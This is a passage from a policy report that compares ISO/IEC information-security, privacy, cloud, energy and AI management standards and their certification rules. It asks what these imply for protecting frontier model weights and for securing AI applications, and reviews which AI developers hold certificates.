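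A provider's certificate doesn't cover its customers either. Amazon tells its customers that they are not certified by association. The payroll firm can use the provider's audit documents as evidence for the tasks the provider performs, but it has to show for itself that it has closed old accounts and switched on the right logs.

### Longer supply chains

ISO27001security criticises the second edition, as it did the first, for treating a cloud service as an arrangement between one provider and one customer. Real services often depend on many companies, including data centre operators, network companies and software suppliers, and the arrangements keep changing. Each additional company brings subcontracts and dependencies that the customer may not be able to see.

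The 2026 text partly addresses this. In one of its examples, a company builds an application on infrastructure rented from a provider and sells the application to others. That company is both a customer and a provider, so it should consider the controls for both roles. The final draft also points to the general control on supply chains in ISO/IEC 27002 and to ISO/IEC 27036-4, a separate standard on the security of cloud suppliers. It describes services that combine several providers, where the customer or one provider coordinates the others, or all of them share resources in a federation. Control 5.39 also includes partners.

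The criticism is therefore somewhat overstated, but the two-column advice still treats a chain of companies as separate pairs of customer and provider. The payroll firm has an agreement with its cloud provider, which may have another with the owner of a data centre. If something goes wrong in the data centre, each company has to pass the news to the next under their contract before it reaches the people whose salaries are in the database.

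AI applications make this harder. The retailer might buy its assistant from a software firm that rents the model from a developer, which runs it on a cloud operator's machines. The developer can train the model to resist prompt injection, the software firm decides which tools the assistant can use, and the retailer sets the refund limit. An AI version of ISO/IEC 27017 would need at least three columns, and the fraudster's email could still succeed if each company relied on the other two to stop it.

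ISO27001security also complains that ISO/IEC 27017 and ISO/IEC 27002 concentrate on reducing risks with controls and give little coverage to avoiding, sharing or accepting them. This gap matters for AI too, because the retailer's safest option may be to avoid the risk by not letting the assistant issue refunds.

### A short text with no minimum strength

The final draft of ISO/IEC 27017 is 38 pages long, including five that match the new controls to the old ones. It is short because ISO/IEC 27002 already covers the ordinary parts of security. The draft advises customers and providers to manage their security risks, but the only standards it treats as essential to its use are ISO/IEC 27002 and a cloud vocabulary. A committee on AI application security could likewise leave out staff vetting and locked doors and write only about what is different in AI. Readers of its standard would not need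 an ISMS, certified or not, and a two-person software firm could take the advice it needed and ignore the rest.

But a text of this kind cannot set a minimum level of protection. According to the final draft's introduction, how far an organisation uses the guidance "depends on the results of the relevant risk assessment", together with any legal or contractual requirements. One provider might give each customer separate physical machines, while another uses software to separate customers on shared machines. Both could list control 8.35 and hold ISO/IEC 27001 certificates that mention ISO/IEC 27017 in the same words. Even if the guidance had specified a degree of separation, a provider could have chosen a weaker one.

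Cloud customers can accept this because they can compare providers and write stricter terms into their contracts. The payroll firm could pay extra for separate machines. The retailer can also bargain with its suppliers, though a small shop will have little influence over a large AI developer. Most people who could be harmed by a theft of model weights have no contract with the developer. If the list of weight controls were structured like ISO/IEC 27017, a developer could adopt the controls that stop ordinary criminals, decline those meant to stop intelligence services, and still have the list named on its certificate.

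## Privacy: ISO/IEC 27701 begins as an extension and becomes independent

ISO/IEC 27701 covers the management of personal data. Unlike the cloud extension, it contains requirements, so an auditor can certify an organisation against it. The 2019 edition extended ISO/IEC 27001, but the edition of 14 October 2025 is standalone. SC 27 has therefore tried both ways of sharing text for the same subject.

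ISO/IEC 27701 calls personal data "personally identifiable information" and distinguishes two roles. A controller decides why and how to use the data, and a processor handles it on the controller's behalf. A payroll firm, for example, is a processor for the salary records of its customers' employees and a controller for its own staff records.

### How the extension worked

SC 27 published the first edition of ISO/IEC 27701 in August 2019. The introduction to ISO/IEC's *Security techniques* (2019) justifies an extension on the grounds that the ISMS is designed to take additional sector requirements "without the need to develop a new Management System". The additional requirements filled only about four pages. Organisations had to read "information security" throughout ISO/IEC 27001 as "information security and privacy". The extension also refined the clauses on context and planning but added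 nothing to the other five.

Clause 4 required the payroll firm to determine whether it was a controller, a processor or both. Clause 6 required it to consider harm to the people in its records as well as to itself. If a clerk emailed one employee's sick pay record to the wrong customer, the firm might lose little, but the employee could suffer a good deal. UKAS, the UK's accreditation body, said in its bulletin *Guidance on applying for an Extension to Scope for ISO/IEC 27701:2019* (2020) that the extension took account of the privacy of the people whose data an organisation processes "in addition to information security".

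ISO/IEC 27701 is a useful precedent for weight protection because it required organisations to assess harm to outsiders, whereas the cloud extension only advises providers to consider their customers' interests. An extension on model weights could similarly require developers to assess harm to the public.

The firm then compared its controls with Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001, as usual, and with the extension's own lists of 31 controls for controllers and 18 for processors. Another chapter added privacy advice to some of the security controls in ISO/IEC 27002.

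A company could get a privacy certificate only in conjunction with an ISMS, as the German certification body TÜV NORD told its customers. European Accreditation's *Accreditation for certification to ISO/IEC 27701:2019* (2020) records a question from FINAS, Finland's accreditation body, which had a client that considered ISO/IEC 27701 an independent standard. FINAS had also noticed accreditation bodies using two different approaches. The consensus was that ISO/IEC 27701 supplemented ISO/IEC 27001, though some bodies disagreed. ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of information security management systems* (2021) set out additional rules for auditing the two together.

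Like the cloud extension, the privacy extension became outdated when SC 27 revised the controls, because it cited the 2013 editions of ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 27002 by date. Certified companies had until about October 2025 to move to the new ISO/IEC 27001, according to BM Certification, another certification body. In the meantime, a company's ISMS could use the new list of controls while its privacy extension still referred to the old one.

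### A change of course

SC 27 at first intended to fix the extension. ISO/IEC started the revision in October 2022, and the draft of January 2023 still had "Extension to ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 27002" in its title. According to the standards catalogue Genorma, that draft had passed its vote by 1 June 2023 and could go forward as a final draft. SC 27 instead produced a second, standalone draft, which ISO/IEC put to a vote in July and August 2024.

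ISO and IEC had withdrawn ISO/IEC 27009, the rules for writing extensions, in May 2023. The foreword to the 2025 edition gives no reason for the redraft, so any connection between the two decisions is uncertain. More than two years passed between the approval of the extension draft and the publication of the standalone standard, so the change probably delayed users of the old edition considerably. It also seems to have confused ISO's web editors, because when the text had reached the final-draft stage, ISO was still telling readers that the new edition "must be implemented in conjunction with" ISO/IEC 27001.

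### What the 2025 edition had to copy

The new edition has its own clauses 4 to 10, which are based on the harmonized structure and require a privacy policy and a privacy risk assessment in place of the security ones. These clauses take up about ten pages, compared with four for the requirements in the extension. ISO/IEC treat only one other standard as essential to its use, ISO/IEC 29100, which defines privacy terms and principles. The introduction mentions ISO/IEC 27001 only as a system that an organisation may want to integrate with the privacy system.

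Very little of the content is new. *Updated version of ISO/IEC 27701 standard released*, an announcement by the Norwegian certification body DNV, describes the requirements and guidance as existing elements of ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 27002 and the 2019 edition. UKAS's *F659 Transition Requirements and Gap Analysis* (2026) matches the two editions clause by clause and rates most of the changes as minor.

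It rates the change in scope as major. The 2019 edition applied to personal data processed "within an ISMS", so the privacy system could not extend beyond the ISMS. The privacy system now has its own boundary, so the payroll firm can include its marketing office's contact list even if it has left that office out of its ISMS.

The edition has 78 controls in three tables:

| Controls for | Number | Examples | Origin |
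|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers | 31 | Identifying the legal basis for using data, recording consent, erasing data | 2019 edition, Annex A |
| Processors | 18 | Keeping to the customer's purposes, disclosing subcontractors | 2019 edition, Annex B |
| Both | 29 | Access rights, backups, logging | ISO/IEC 27002 |

The 49 privacy controls are the same as in 2019, with almost unchanged titles. SC 27 had to copy in the 29 security controls so that the standard could do without Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001. The contents list of the ISO/IEC final draft includes all 29, with titles that match those in the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27002.

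Fourteen of them are organisational and cover security policies, roles, the classification, labelling and transfer of information, identity management, access rights, supplier agreements, incident planning and response, legal requirements, the protection of records, independent reviews and compliance with internal rules. Two concern staff and cover training and confidentiality agreements. Three are physical and cover clear desks, storage media and equipment disposal. The other ten are technical and cover users' devices, authentication, backups, logging, cryptography, the development life cycle, application security requirements, system architecture, outsourced development and test data.

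SC 27 appears to have picked the controls for which the 2019 edition had privacy advice to add. That is reasonable for an extension, where the rest of ISO/IEC 27002 still applies, but it works less well for a standalone standard, because a control can be vital to privacy without needing privacy-specific advice. Sixty-four of the 93 controls in ISO/IEC 27002 have no counterpart in the new tables. They include malware protection, technical vulnerability management, network security, staff vetting and the physical security of offices.

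Suppose the payroll firm had only a privacy system, and criminals used malware to copy its salary records. This would be a privacy breach, but none of the 78 control titles would have reminded the firm to guard against malware. A competent risk assessment should have identified the threat anyway, but if it didn't, the firm could no longer catch the omission by comparing its controls with Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001.

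### Who gains from independence

The fullest official explanation is in *Newsletter No.7 (Q3 2025)* (2025) from ISO/IEC JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 27. In it, Alan Shipman and two BSI employees write that the new edition is "easier to adopt and certify independently", and that separate certification reduces dependency and cost. They don't estimate the savings.

BSI writes in *ISO/IEC 27701:2025 and the shift to flexible privacy management* that organisations often treated privacy management as an additional layer rather than a priority because it depended on an ISMS. BSI's examples of privacy work include establishing a legal basis for collecting data, obtaining consent and handling requests for deletion. Security controls do little for any of these. The payroll firm could keep its records safe from thieves and still break the law by using them to advertise loans to employees.

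The change mainly benefits organisations that handle personal data but don't want a full ISMS, as GRC Solutions' *ISO/IEC 27701:2025 how it helps organisations demonstrate GDPR and global privacy compliance* points out. A small recruitment agency, for instance, may have customers who ask about privacy but never about ISO/IEC 27001. The benefit is real, although we would expect BSI, DNV and GRC Solutions to welcome the change anyway, since they all have services to sell to such organisations.

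Companies that already have an ISMS gain less because they now have two sets of management clauses to meet and 29 security controls that appear in both standards. The shared structure limits the extra work, since one internal audit programme or management review can serve both systems. If both systems have the same scope, a certification body may also be able to combine parts of the audits, according to Brand Compliance's *ISO 27701 certification for your organization*.

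### Drift, and a thinner foundation

The copied controls can diverge from the originals. If SC 27 revises the logging control in ISO/IEC 27002, the version in ISO/IEC 27701 will stay the same until someone revises that standard too. A company certified to both could then have to follow two different versions of the control.

The extension had a similar problem because it cited the 2013 editions of ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 27002. When ISO replaced ISO/IEC 27002, the extension still referred readers to the old text, whereas a standalone standard would at least have remained complete. SC 27 could have avoided this by citing both standards without dates, so that the latest editions applied automatically. But the extension matched its advice to individual clauses and controls, and many of those references would have broken when SC 27 renumbered the controls. Anyone who writes an AI extension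 will also have to choose between dated and undated references, and undated ones become riskier the more closely the text follows individual controls.

Independence has also made the certificate less informative about security. Customers could infer from a certificate to the 2019 edition that the holder had a certified ISMS, but they can't infer this from a certificate to the 2025 edition, so they have to ask for the ISO/IEC 27001 certificate as well. BSI itself advises that a strong information security programme "remains essential". BBB National Programs' *ISO 27701 Becomes a Standalone Standard* raises the question of how the change will affect the credibility of privacy programmes, though this American organisation has an interest too, since it promotes other privacy certifications to fill the gaps.

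A standalone standard looks like a worse choice for weight protection than it was for privacy. Almost all of weight protection is security, and it relies heavily on controls that ISO/IEC 27701 left out, such as network defences, staff vetting and guarded buildings. A standalone standard would have to copy in far more than 29 controls or accept serious gaps. Its main advantage is sparing small organisations the expense of an ISMS, which would matter little to companies that can afford to train frontier models. It would matter much more in AI application security, where many of the firms are small.

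### New rules for auditors

The independent privacy standard needed separate rules for its auditors, so ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 27706 on the same day as the new ISO/IEC 27701. ISO and IEC explain that ISO/IEC 27706 applies to certification bodies, not to the companies they certify.

ISO/IEC 27706 replaces the 2021 technical specification, which consisted of about nine pages of additions to ISO/IEC 27006, the rules for ISMS audits. The new standard is 24 pages long and builds directly on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems. It has annexes on audit time and on what auditors need to know. UKAS's *Transition Arrangements for Privacy Information Management Systems* (2026) adds that audit times depend partly on whether the client is a controller or a processor.

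ISO/IEC copied some of the text here too, taking the definition of a certification document from the ISMS audit rules and replacing "information security management system" with "privacy information management system". A committee that chose a standalone format for AI security would probably have to produce and maintain a second document of this kind.

Existing certificates don't transfer automatically. Under the UKAS timetable, certification bodies have until 31 October 2027 to complete their own transition and until 31 October 2028 to move their clients. Certificates to the 2019 edition become invalid the next day. The Singapore Accreditation Council's *SAC Announces Transition to New Privacy Information Management System Standard* sets the same two deadlines. The council also requires certification bodies to submit a new application for privacy accreditation, which it will issue separately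 from their ISMS accreditation.

Transition deadlines vary. SIS Certifications' *Transition Audit Approach* (2026), which falls under a different accreditation body, gives clients only until 31 October 2027, so a certificate holder needs to ask its own certifier which date applies. The rules were slow to appear, which DNV attributes to the standard's new independence. UKAS still expects the review of a certification body's changes to take as little as 1.75 days, because the changes are few.

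For the payroll firm, the move should be fairly easy. It has to define the scope of its privacy system, set privacy objectives and match its controls to the new tables, but it has already done most of the work these steps require. After that, it could let its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate lapse and keep its privacy certificate, which was impossible when ISO/IEC 27701 was an extension.

### Why it is not a GDPR certification

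The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, has its own certification system, which does not include ISO/IEC 27701 certificates. Article 42 provides for certificates showing that particular processing operations comply with the regulation. A data protection authority or the European Data Protection Board must approve the criteria. Where a national accreditation body accredits the certifiers, Article 43 requires it to use ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services. ISO/IEC 27706 builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1 instead, because the auditors it covers certify management systems.

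The payroll firm might have a procedure for deciding how long to keep the records of people who have left their jobs. An ISO/IEC 27701 auditor would check that the procedure exists, that it takes account of the law and that staff follow it. An assessor under Article 42 would decide whether the processing itself met the approved criteria, including those on retention. If the firm kept the records for thirty years without good reason, a diligent ISO auditor might well object, but only the Article 42 assessor would be deciding whether to certify the processing.

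ISO/IEC 27701 contains a table that matches its clauses to articles of the GDPR. The table is informative, which in ISO's terms means it imposes no requirements, and it doesn't make conformity with the standard equivalent to compliance with the law. ISO (2025) claims only that the standard "helps demonstrate compliance" with privacy regulations. According to CADE's *ISO updates global privacy standard ISO 27701*, ISO also warns against mistaking certification for full legal compliance. Even a company certified under Article 42 of the GDPR remains responsible for complying with the regulation.

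A government would need something closer to Article 42, with approved criteria and accredited assessors, to check whether the protection of a particular model's weights meets a fixed standard.

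## AI management: ISO/IEC 42001 shares a structure with ISO 27001, not its controls

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, which consists of the policies, roles, assessments and reviews an organisation has in place to develop, provide or use AI responsibly. It is a standalone standard with its own clauses, controls and certificates, although many people think of it as an extension of ISO/IEC 27001. The privacy standard did begin as such an extension, but ISO/IEC 42001 has been standalone since it was first published.

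### A different committee and a different list of controls

It is easy to mistake ISO/IEC 42001 for an extension of ISO 27001. ISO (2023) sells the two standards together at a 10 percent discount as an "AI and information security management package". Dhiman (2026) notes in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that security teams may pursue ISO/IEC 42001 as an extension of ISO 27001. The introduction to ISO/IEC 42001 also describes an AI management system as a way "to extend the existing management structures", but these are the organisation's own structures, not another standard.

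SC 27 wrote ISO/IEC 27001, and SC 42, the joint subcommittee for AI, wrote ISO/IEC 42001. India has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024). The standard lists only one other document as essential to its use, the AI vocabulary ISO/IEC 22989. Its definition of information security comes from ISO/IEC 27000, but an organisation could be certified to ISO/IEC 42001 without reading ISO/IEC 27001.

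Both committees started from the harmonized structure, so clauses 4 to 10 look alike in the two standards, but each committee made its own additions. SC 42 added a requirement in clause 4.1 that organisations determine their role, such as producer, provider or customer of an AI system. It did not include the item on interfaces and dependencies that SC 27 had added to clause 4.3, which covers scope. A developer that certifies its chatbot to ISO/IEC 42001 must control relevant products and services from outside suppliers, but clause 4.3 doesn't explicitly require it to consider how the chatbot connects to the rest of the company.

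Risk treatment follows the same steps as in ISO/IEC 27001, but Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 is a different list, with 38 controls under nine headings:

| Heading | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | Writing an AI policy |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Giving staff a way to report concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Documenting the data, tools and computers a system uses |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Assessing effects on society |
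| Life cycle | 9 | Defining tests for a system, keeping event logs |
| Data | 5 | Recording where data came from |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | Planning how to tell users about incidents |
| Use of AI | 3 | Keeping a system to its intended use |
| Third parties and customers | 3 | Allocating responsibilities along the supply chain |

The standard is usually described as having nine objectives, one per heading, although the life cycle heading contains two. A few controls resemble ones in ISO/IEC 27001 but have a different purpose. For instance, the guidance on event logs is mainly for checking that an AI system works as intended, rather than for detecting intruders.

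Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001 gives advice on each control, so the standard needs no companion like ISO/IEC 27002. As in ISO/IEC 27001, an organisation may leave out any control if it can justify the omission. Google Cloud's customer page *ISO/IEC 42001* accurately states that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

### Harm to people and society

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an AI system impact assessment, which has no equivalent in ISO/IEC 27001. Under clause 6.1.4, an organisation must determine how a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. It must document the result, consider it in its risk assessment, and repeat the impact assessment at planned intervals or when it proposes significant changes.

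The retailer with the refund assistant would use the two standards to look for different problems. Under ISO/IEC 27001, it would assess risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its information, and should identify the fraudster's email as one. An impact assessment under ISO/IEC 42001 starts with the people the assistant affects. The assistant might reject valid claims from customers who write poor English, or leave an elderly customer with no way to reach a person. Neither problem involves an attacker or a loss of information, so a security risk assessment could easily miss both. Annex B suggests considering fairness, financial consequences, accessibility and human rights, as well as the particular needs of children, elderly people and workers. Its examples of effects on society include misinformation and national security.

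The ordinary risk assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 (clause 6.1.2) must also cover each risk's consequences "to the organization, individuals and societies". A frontier developer that listed the theft of its weights as a risk would have to assess the harm to others as well as its own losses, whereas ISO/IEC 27001 would let it consider only its own. The 2019 privacy extension required companies to consider harm to the people in their records. ISO/IEC 42001 adds harm to society as a whole, which is closer to what a committee on weight protection would need.

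ISO/IEC 42001 still leaves the developer a lot of discretion. The developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and identifies risks by asking what could help or hinder its own AI objectives. If those objectives don't mention security, it might never identify model theft as a risk. The impact assessment may not catch this either. A criminal running a stolen model is arguably foreseeable misuse, but the clause seems to be mainly about deployed systems, and the developer may not have deployed the model yet. Outsiders might not learn of the omission, because the developer decides who sees the results.

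Clause 6.1.4 does not limit the impact assessment to systems that could have a high impact, although Dhiman describes it as necessary only for those. Dhiman's reading may come from Annex B, which advises organisations to define the circumstances that call for an assessment, such as how critical or automated a system is. An organisation that skipped the assessment for its minor systems would risk an objection from its auditor.

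### What ISO/IEC 42001 says about security

Most references to security in ISO/IEC 42001 are brief. The introduction names it alongside safety, fairness and transparency as one aspect of trustworthy AI. Annex B recommends considering who is responsible for security, which experts the organisation needs and whether its use of data creates security problems. Annex C includes security in its list of possible objectives, according to the contents list of Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001* (2023). The annex also has seven headings for sources of risk, including hardware problems, the level of automation and the readiness of the technology, but none is about attackers.

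Two passages in Annex B name specific attacks: data poisoning, model stealing and model inversion (working out a model's training data from its answers). The advice on documenting a system's design gives these as examples of threats to consider. The advice on operating a system recommends that organisations identify such threats to the AI they develop or use. Neither passage recommends a defence. A few paragraphs later, after an example about error rates, the annex advises organisations to check whether existing measures can handle "these issues" and to add new ones if not. It isn't clear whether "these issues" refers to attacks or poor performance.

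ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't specify whether "model stealing" means the theft of weights or, as security researchers often use the term, querying a model many times and training a copy on its answers. The standard's controls on resources would lead a developer to document its models and the computers that store them, so it would at least have an inventory of what a thief might want. But Annex A has no control on who may copy a model, how much data may leave a research cluster or which employees need vetting. The general controls in ISO/IEC 27001 are much more useful for preventing theft of this kind.

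Neither passage mentions prompt injection, although both lists are open-ended. Several of the 38 controls would still help the retailer. It would have to consider defining tests for the assistant, logging its use and keeping it to its intended purpose. Another control calls for allocating responsibilities among the organisation, its partners, suppliers, customers and third parties. This suits a chain of companies better than the two columns of ISO/IEC 27017, because one agreement could cover the retailer, the software firm and the model developer. However, the retailer could adopt all of these controls without ever testing how its assistant responds to a hostile email.

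*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for scoring AI risks, makes the related criticism that ISO/IEC 42001 has no technical classification of AI failures and no method for scoring how exposed a system is. An auditor therefore has no standard list of attacks to check the retailer's assessment against.

SC 42 seems to have deliberately left most security to other standards. According to the introduction to ISO/IEC 42001, organisations should concentrate on "features that are unique to AI". Under the standard, they must also identify any controls they need beyond Annex A, and may take them from existing sources. ISO/IEC 27001 is an obvious source of controls for protecting model weights, as is ISO/IEC 27090, SC 27's guidance on attacks against AI, for application security.

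### Running the two systems together

A company that adopts both standards has to decide which management system will deal with attacks on its AI. Pötsch (2024), in *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act*, argues for putting AI security controls in the information security management system (ISMS) and leaving issues such as ethics and data quality to the AI management system. The retailer would then manage its defences against prompt injection with its other security controls, and deal with unfair refusals through the AI management system.

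Pötsch tested this idea by comparing IT-Grundschutz with an AI security framework from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. IT-Grundschutz is a detailed catalogue of security modules from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and is compatible with ISO/IEC 27001. Pötsch first identified common uses of AI and the data, models and equipment they need, then checked which of these the existing German modules covered. Modules on backups, cloud services and outsourcing, among others, could be used for AI. To cover the rest, Pötsch proposed four new modules, on AI governance, data, models and platforms.

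The result gives some support for extending an ISMS to cover AI security, because much of the old catalogue was still usable and a few additions covered the gaps. But Pötsch compared documents and did not try the modules in any organisation. The paper gives each new module only a paragraph, so it is hard to judge whether the controls would stop an attack. It cites a book that Pötsch co-wrote for its claim that companies can add an AI management system with "minimal effort". For the claim that ISO/IEC 42001 builds on ISO 27001, it cites an article from 2021, two years before ISO/IEC 42001 came out.

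The boundary between the two systems is still unclear in places, although Pötsch also claims to have clearly defined it for the first time. The security module on data and the AI management system both cover documenting where data came from, so a company that divided the work this way would still have to decide who keeps the records on its training data. The security module on models includes environmental impact, which has little to do with security.

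Pötsch also proposes a German national version of ISO/IEC 42001, adapted to the EU's AI Act, because the international text doesn't cover all of the Act's requirements. Europe's standards bodies have since adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard. The Slovenian edition, SIST's *Information technology* (2026), keeps the title and scope of the 2023 text, so adoption alone probably hasn't filled those gaps.

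In a later paper, Dhiman discusses how to combine ISO/IEC 42001 with the AI Act and a voluntary framework from NIST, the American standards agency. Dhiman warns that companies treating the three as separate projects end up with separate AI inventories, risk registers and monitoring reports. The proposed alternative is one library of controls and evidence for all three, with a separate judgment of risk under each.

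The same approach could work for ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001. The retailer could show the refund assistant's logs to both sets of auditors, one looking for signs of fraud and the other for valid claims that the assistant had rejected. Logs that recorded payments but not refusals, for example, might be good enough only for the first purpose. Sharing evidence should save work, but Dhiman acknowledges that nobody has tested the model in the field, and neither paper measures the savings.

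### Rules for the certifiers

Certification bodies follow a separate standard when they audit AI management systems, as they do for privacy. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI-specific requirements, including what auditors need to know, to the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1.

Some of the additions concern conflicts of interest. NABCB reproduces a clause on what a certification body may do without acting as a consultant to its client. It may lecture on AI management systems in courses open to the public, provided it sticks to generic, publicly available information. This exemption doesn't cover courses for a single client. It may also review a client's system before the audit, but only to determine the scope and the client's readiness. A certifier could ask the retailer whether it had finished its impact assessment, but should not help to write it.

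The first certificates came before ISO and IEC had published a standard on auditing AI management systems. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced an accredited certificate in November 2024, and Google and Anthropic followed within two months. Their auditors worked from ISO/IEC 17021-1. Schellman, which certified Anthropic, describes itself in its *ISO Certificate Directory* as the first firm to receive accreditation for ISO 42001 from ANAB, an American accreditation body.

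Accreditation has spread since then. CEPA, a think tank, reports that UKAS accredited BSI in January 2026. BSI (2026) announced on 10 March that ANAB had accredited it, in addition to the British and Dutch accreditation bodies. Buyers have more reason to check who issued early certificates, and under which rules, than they do for later ones, though the early certificates are not necessarily worse.

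### Which frontier developers hold certificates

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say they are certified to both standards. The scope of their certificates is harder to establish because the companies describe it in very different levels of detail.

Anthropic (2025) announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on 13 January 2025 and called itself one of the first frontier labs to have one. The announcement presents the certificate as independent validation of "a comprehensive framework to identify, assess and mitigate potential risks". It doesn't give the scope and refers readers to the certificate on the company's Trust Center. If the certificate runs for the usual three years, it is due to expire in January 2028. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) has an ISO/IEC 42001 entry dated 21 October 2025.

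Anthropic's customer help page lists certificates for ISO 27001:2022 and ISO/IEC 42001:2023. Anthropic says the page is about "our commercial products such as Claude for Work and the Anthropic API" and addresses consumer products such as Claude Free and Pro separately. Neither the announcement nor the help page mentions research clusters or unreleased models, so a reader would need to check the certificates to find out whether they cover these.

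OpenAI's *Security & privacy* says the company's ISO 27001 certificate covers the systems that support "the OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, and ChatGPT Edu services". The company's AI management system has a wider scope, covering "consumer and business AI products and models" in OpenAI's role as both a producer and a provider of AI. The page displays an ISO 42001 certification badge but doesn't name the certifier.

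OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a table from 28 July, lists more products under ISO 27001, adding the coding assistant Codex and the versions of ChatGPT for healthcare and for teachers. The table doesn't include consumer ChatGPT or ISO/IEC 42001. Because OpenAI's pages differ on whether Codex is covered, a customer would have to check the certificate and the Statement of Applicability.

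OpenAI's *Trust Portal* also describes the company's products as "ISO 27001, 27017, 27018, and 27701 certified". This is misleading for the two cloud standards, ISO/IEC 27017 and ISO/IEC 27018, because an ISO 27001 certificate can mention them only as lists used for comparison. The portal nevertheless claims that OpenAI's controls conform to both.

Google announced certification for its Gemini app on 6 December 2024 and for Google Cloud on 18 December, the latter in *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified* (Manfra, 2024). Google Workspace is now certified too. Google Cloud keeps a product-by-product list of the services in scope for its cloud certifications in general, which includes Gemini Code Assist and Generative AI on Vertex AI. The list was last changed on 16 July 2026.

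Google (2024) told customers that the ISO 42001 certificate shows that Gemini "has been developed, deployed, and maintained responsibly". This goes too far, because the auditors certify a management system, not a particular model. EY CertifyPoint, a certification body that has audited other Google management systems, is more careful about what its certificates show. Its *ISO 27001 certificate* (2024, since expired) notes that the audit relied on samples and offers no assurance about how well the company performs. Its *Cloud QMS master certificate* (2026), for quality management, repeats the disclaimer and adds that Google may not use the certificate to label products or services.

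xAI, the developer of Grok, has made weaker claims. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) states that the company "references" ISO/IEC 42001, which commits it to very little and is not certification. xAI's *Security*, a set of answers for customers, reports compliance with SOC 2, an American scheme for auditing security controls, and refers them to a trust centre for its certifications. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for xAI* (2026) include a questionnaire about Grok's security controls, which companies fill in themselves.

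### Models in one scope, security controls in another

OpenAI holds both certificates, but their scopes leave outsiders unsure whether its model weights are protected from theft. Its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate names models, but that standard has almost nothing on preventing their theft. The relevant controls are in ISO/IEC 27001, and OpenAI's certificate for that standard names services for businesses, developers and universities.

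When customers use a model through the API, its weights sit on the machines that run the service, so OpenAI's ISMS should cover those copies. But the weights of a model still in training may be on a research cluster that serves no customers, and the published scope doesn't mention one. OpenAI would have to consider how the cluster connects to the certified services, but it could treat the cluster as an outside system and certify only the services' side of the connection.

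Cloud providers may also hold copies of a model, since developers often sell their models through them. These providers have their own certificates, again mostly for named products. The AWS certificate at first covered four services, including Bedrock, which sells access to models from several developers. AWS passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings. Bell (2025) announced Microsoft's certificate for its office assistant in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification*. Another certificate covers Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry Models, which include OpenAI's models, according to Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft’s Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*.

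Gauthier and Leist, in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, explain that IBM's certificate covers the management system behind its Granite models. A certificate's scope can therefore centre on models instead of the products built on them. But IBM publishes Granite's weights, so it doesn't need to keep them secret. A developer that needs to keep its weights secret could similarly define the scope of its ISO 27001 certificate as every system that stores or handles the weights of its frontier models, including unreleased ones.

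## Energy networks and car makers: extensions that a regulator or customer requires

ISO/IEC 27001 lets a frontier developer decide whether its certificate covers its model weights. In two industries, a regulator or customer makes this kind of decision instead. Germany's energy regulator decides which systems the operators of electricity and gas networks must include in their ISMS. Car makers decide which of their secrets a supplier must prove it can protect, and how thoroughly an assessor must check that protection.

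### An energy extension becomes compulsory

Electricity and gas networks rely on control systems that operate switches and valves at distant, often unstaffed sites. ISO/IEC 27019 extends ISO/IEC 27002 to these systems, much as ISO 27799 does for health care and ISO/IEC 27011 for telecommunications. ISO/IEC 27019 grew out of a 2012 German specification, according to *Praxisleitfaden IT-Sicherheitskatalog* (2015), a guide from Bitkom and VKU, the trade associations for digital companies and municipal utilities. The 2017 edition added controls for securing control centres and remote sites, managing old equipment and keeping communications working in an emergency.

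The current edition dates from 2024. The contents list of the German version, published by the national standards body DIN (2026), marks the added energy controls with the letters ENR and includes controls numbered 5.38 and 5.39. The cloud extension uses the same two numbers. A utility that runs part of its business in the cloud therefore has to write down which standard each number comes from. An AI extension that continued the numbering would add a third control numbered 5.38.

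ISO/IEC 27019 is guidance, but German law made it binding on energy network operators in 2015. Section 11 of the Energy Industry Act required operators to protect the computer systems needed for secure operation. It left the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, to define adequate protection in an IT security catalogue, in consultation with the Federal Office for Information Security. The regulator published the catalogue on 12 August 2015 and gave operators until 31 January 2018 to introduce an ISMS and have it certified.

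The duty applied to network operators of every size. Bitkom and VKU put the number of distribution operators at just under 900 for electricity and 700 for gas, though a company that runs both kinds of network may be counted twice. Operators could not substitute other measures they considered adequate. In December 2018 the regulator issued a second catalogue, for power plants and other energy installations that counted as critical infrastructure.

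### What the regulator fixed

Most of the catalogue is ordinary ISO 27001, so the operator still assesses its own risks and chooses its own controls. Bitkom and VKU explain that the operator must identify every connection between a substation and the outside world and decide how to protect each one. The catalogue contains no general requirement to install virus scanners.

The regulator added several duties to this process. Operators must take account of ISO/IEC 27019 and draw up a network structure plan that lists the relevant applications, systems and components and shows how they connect to each other and to other networks. They also had to name a contact person by 30 November 2015. This person must be able to tell the regulator promptly how far the operator has implemented the catalogue, what incidents have occurred, what caused them and what the operator has done to prevent a repeat.

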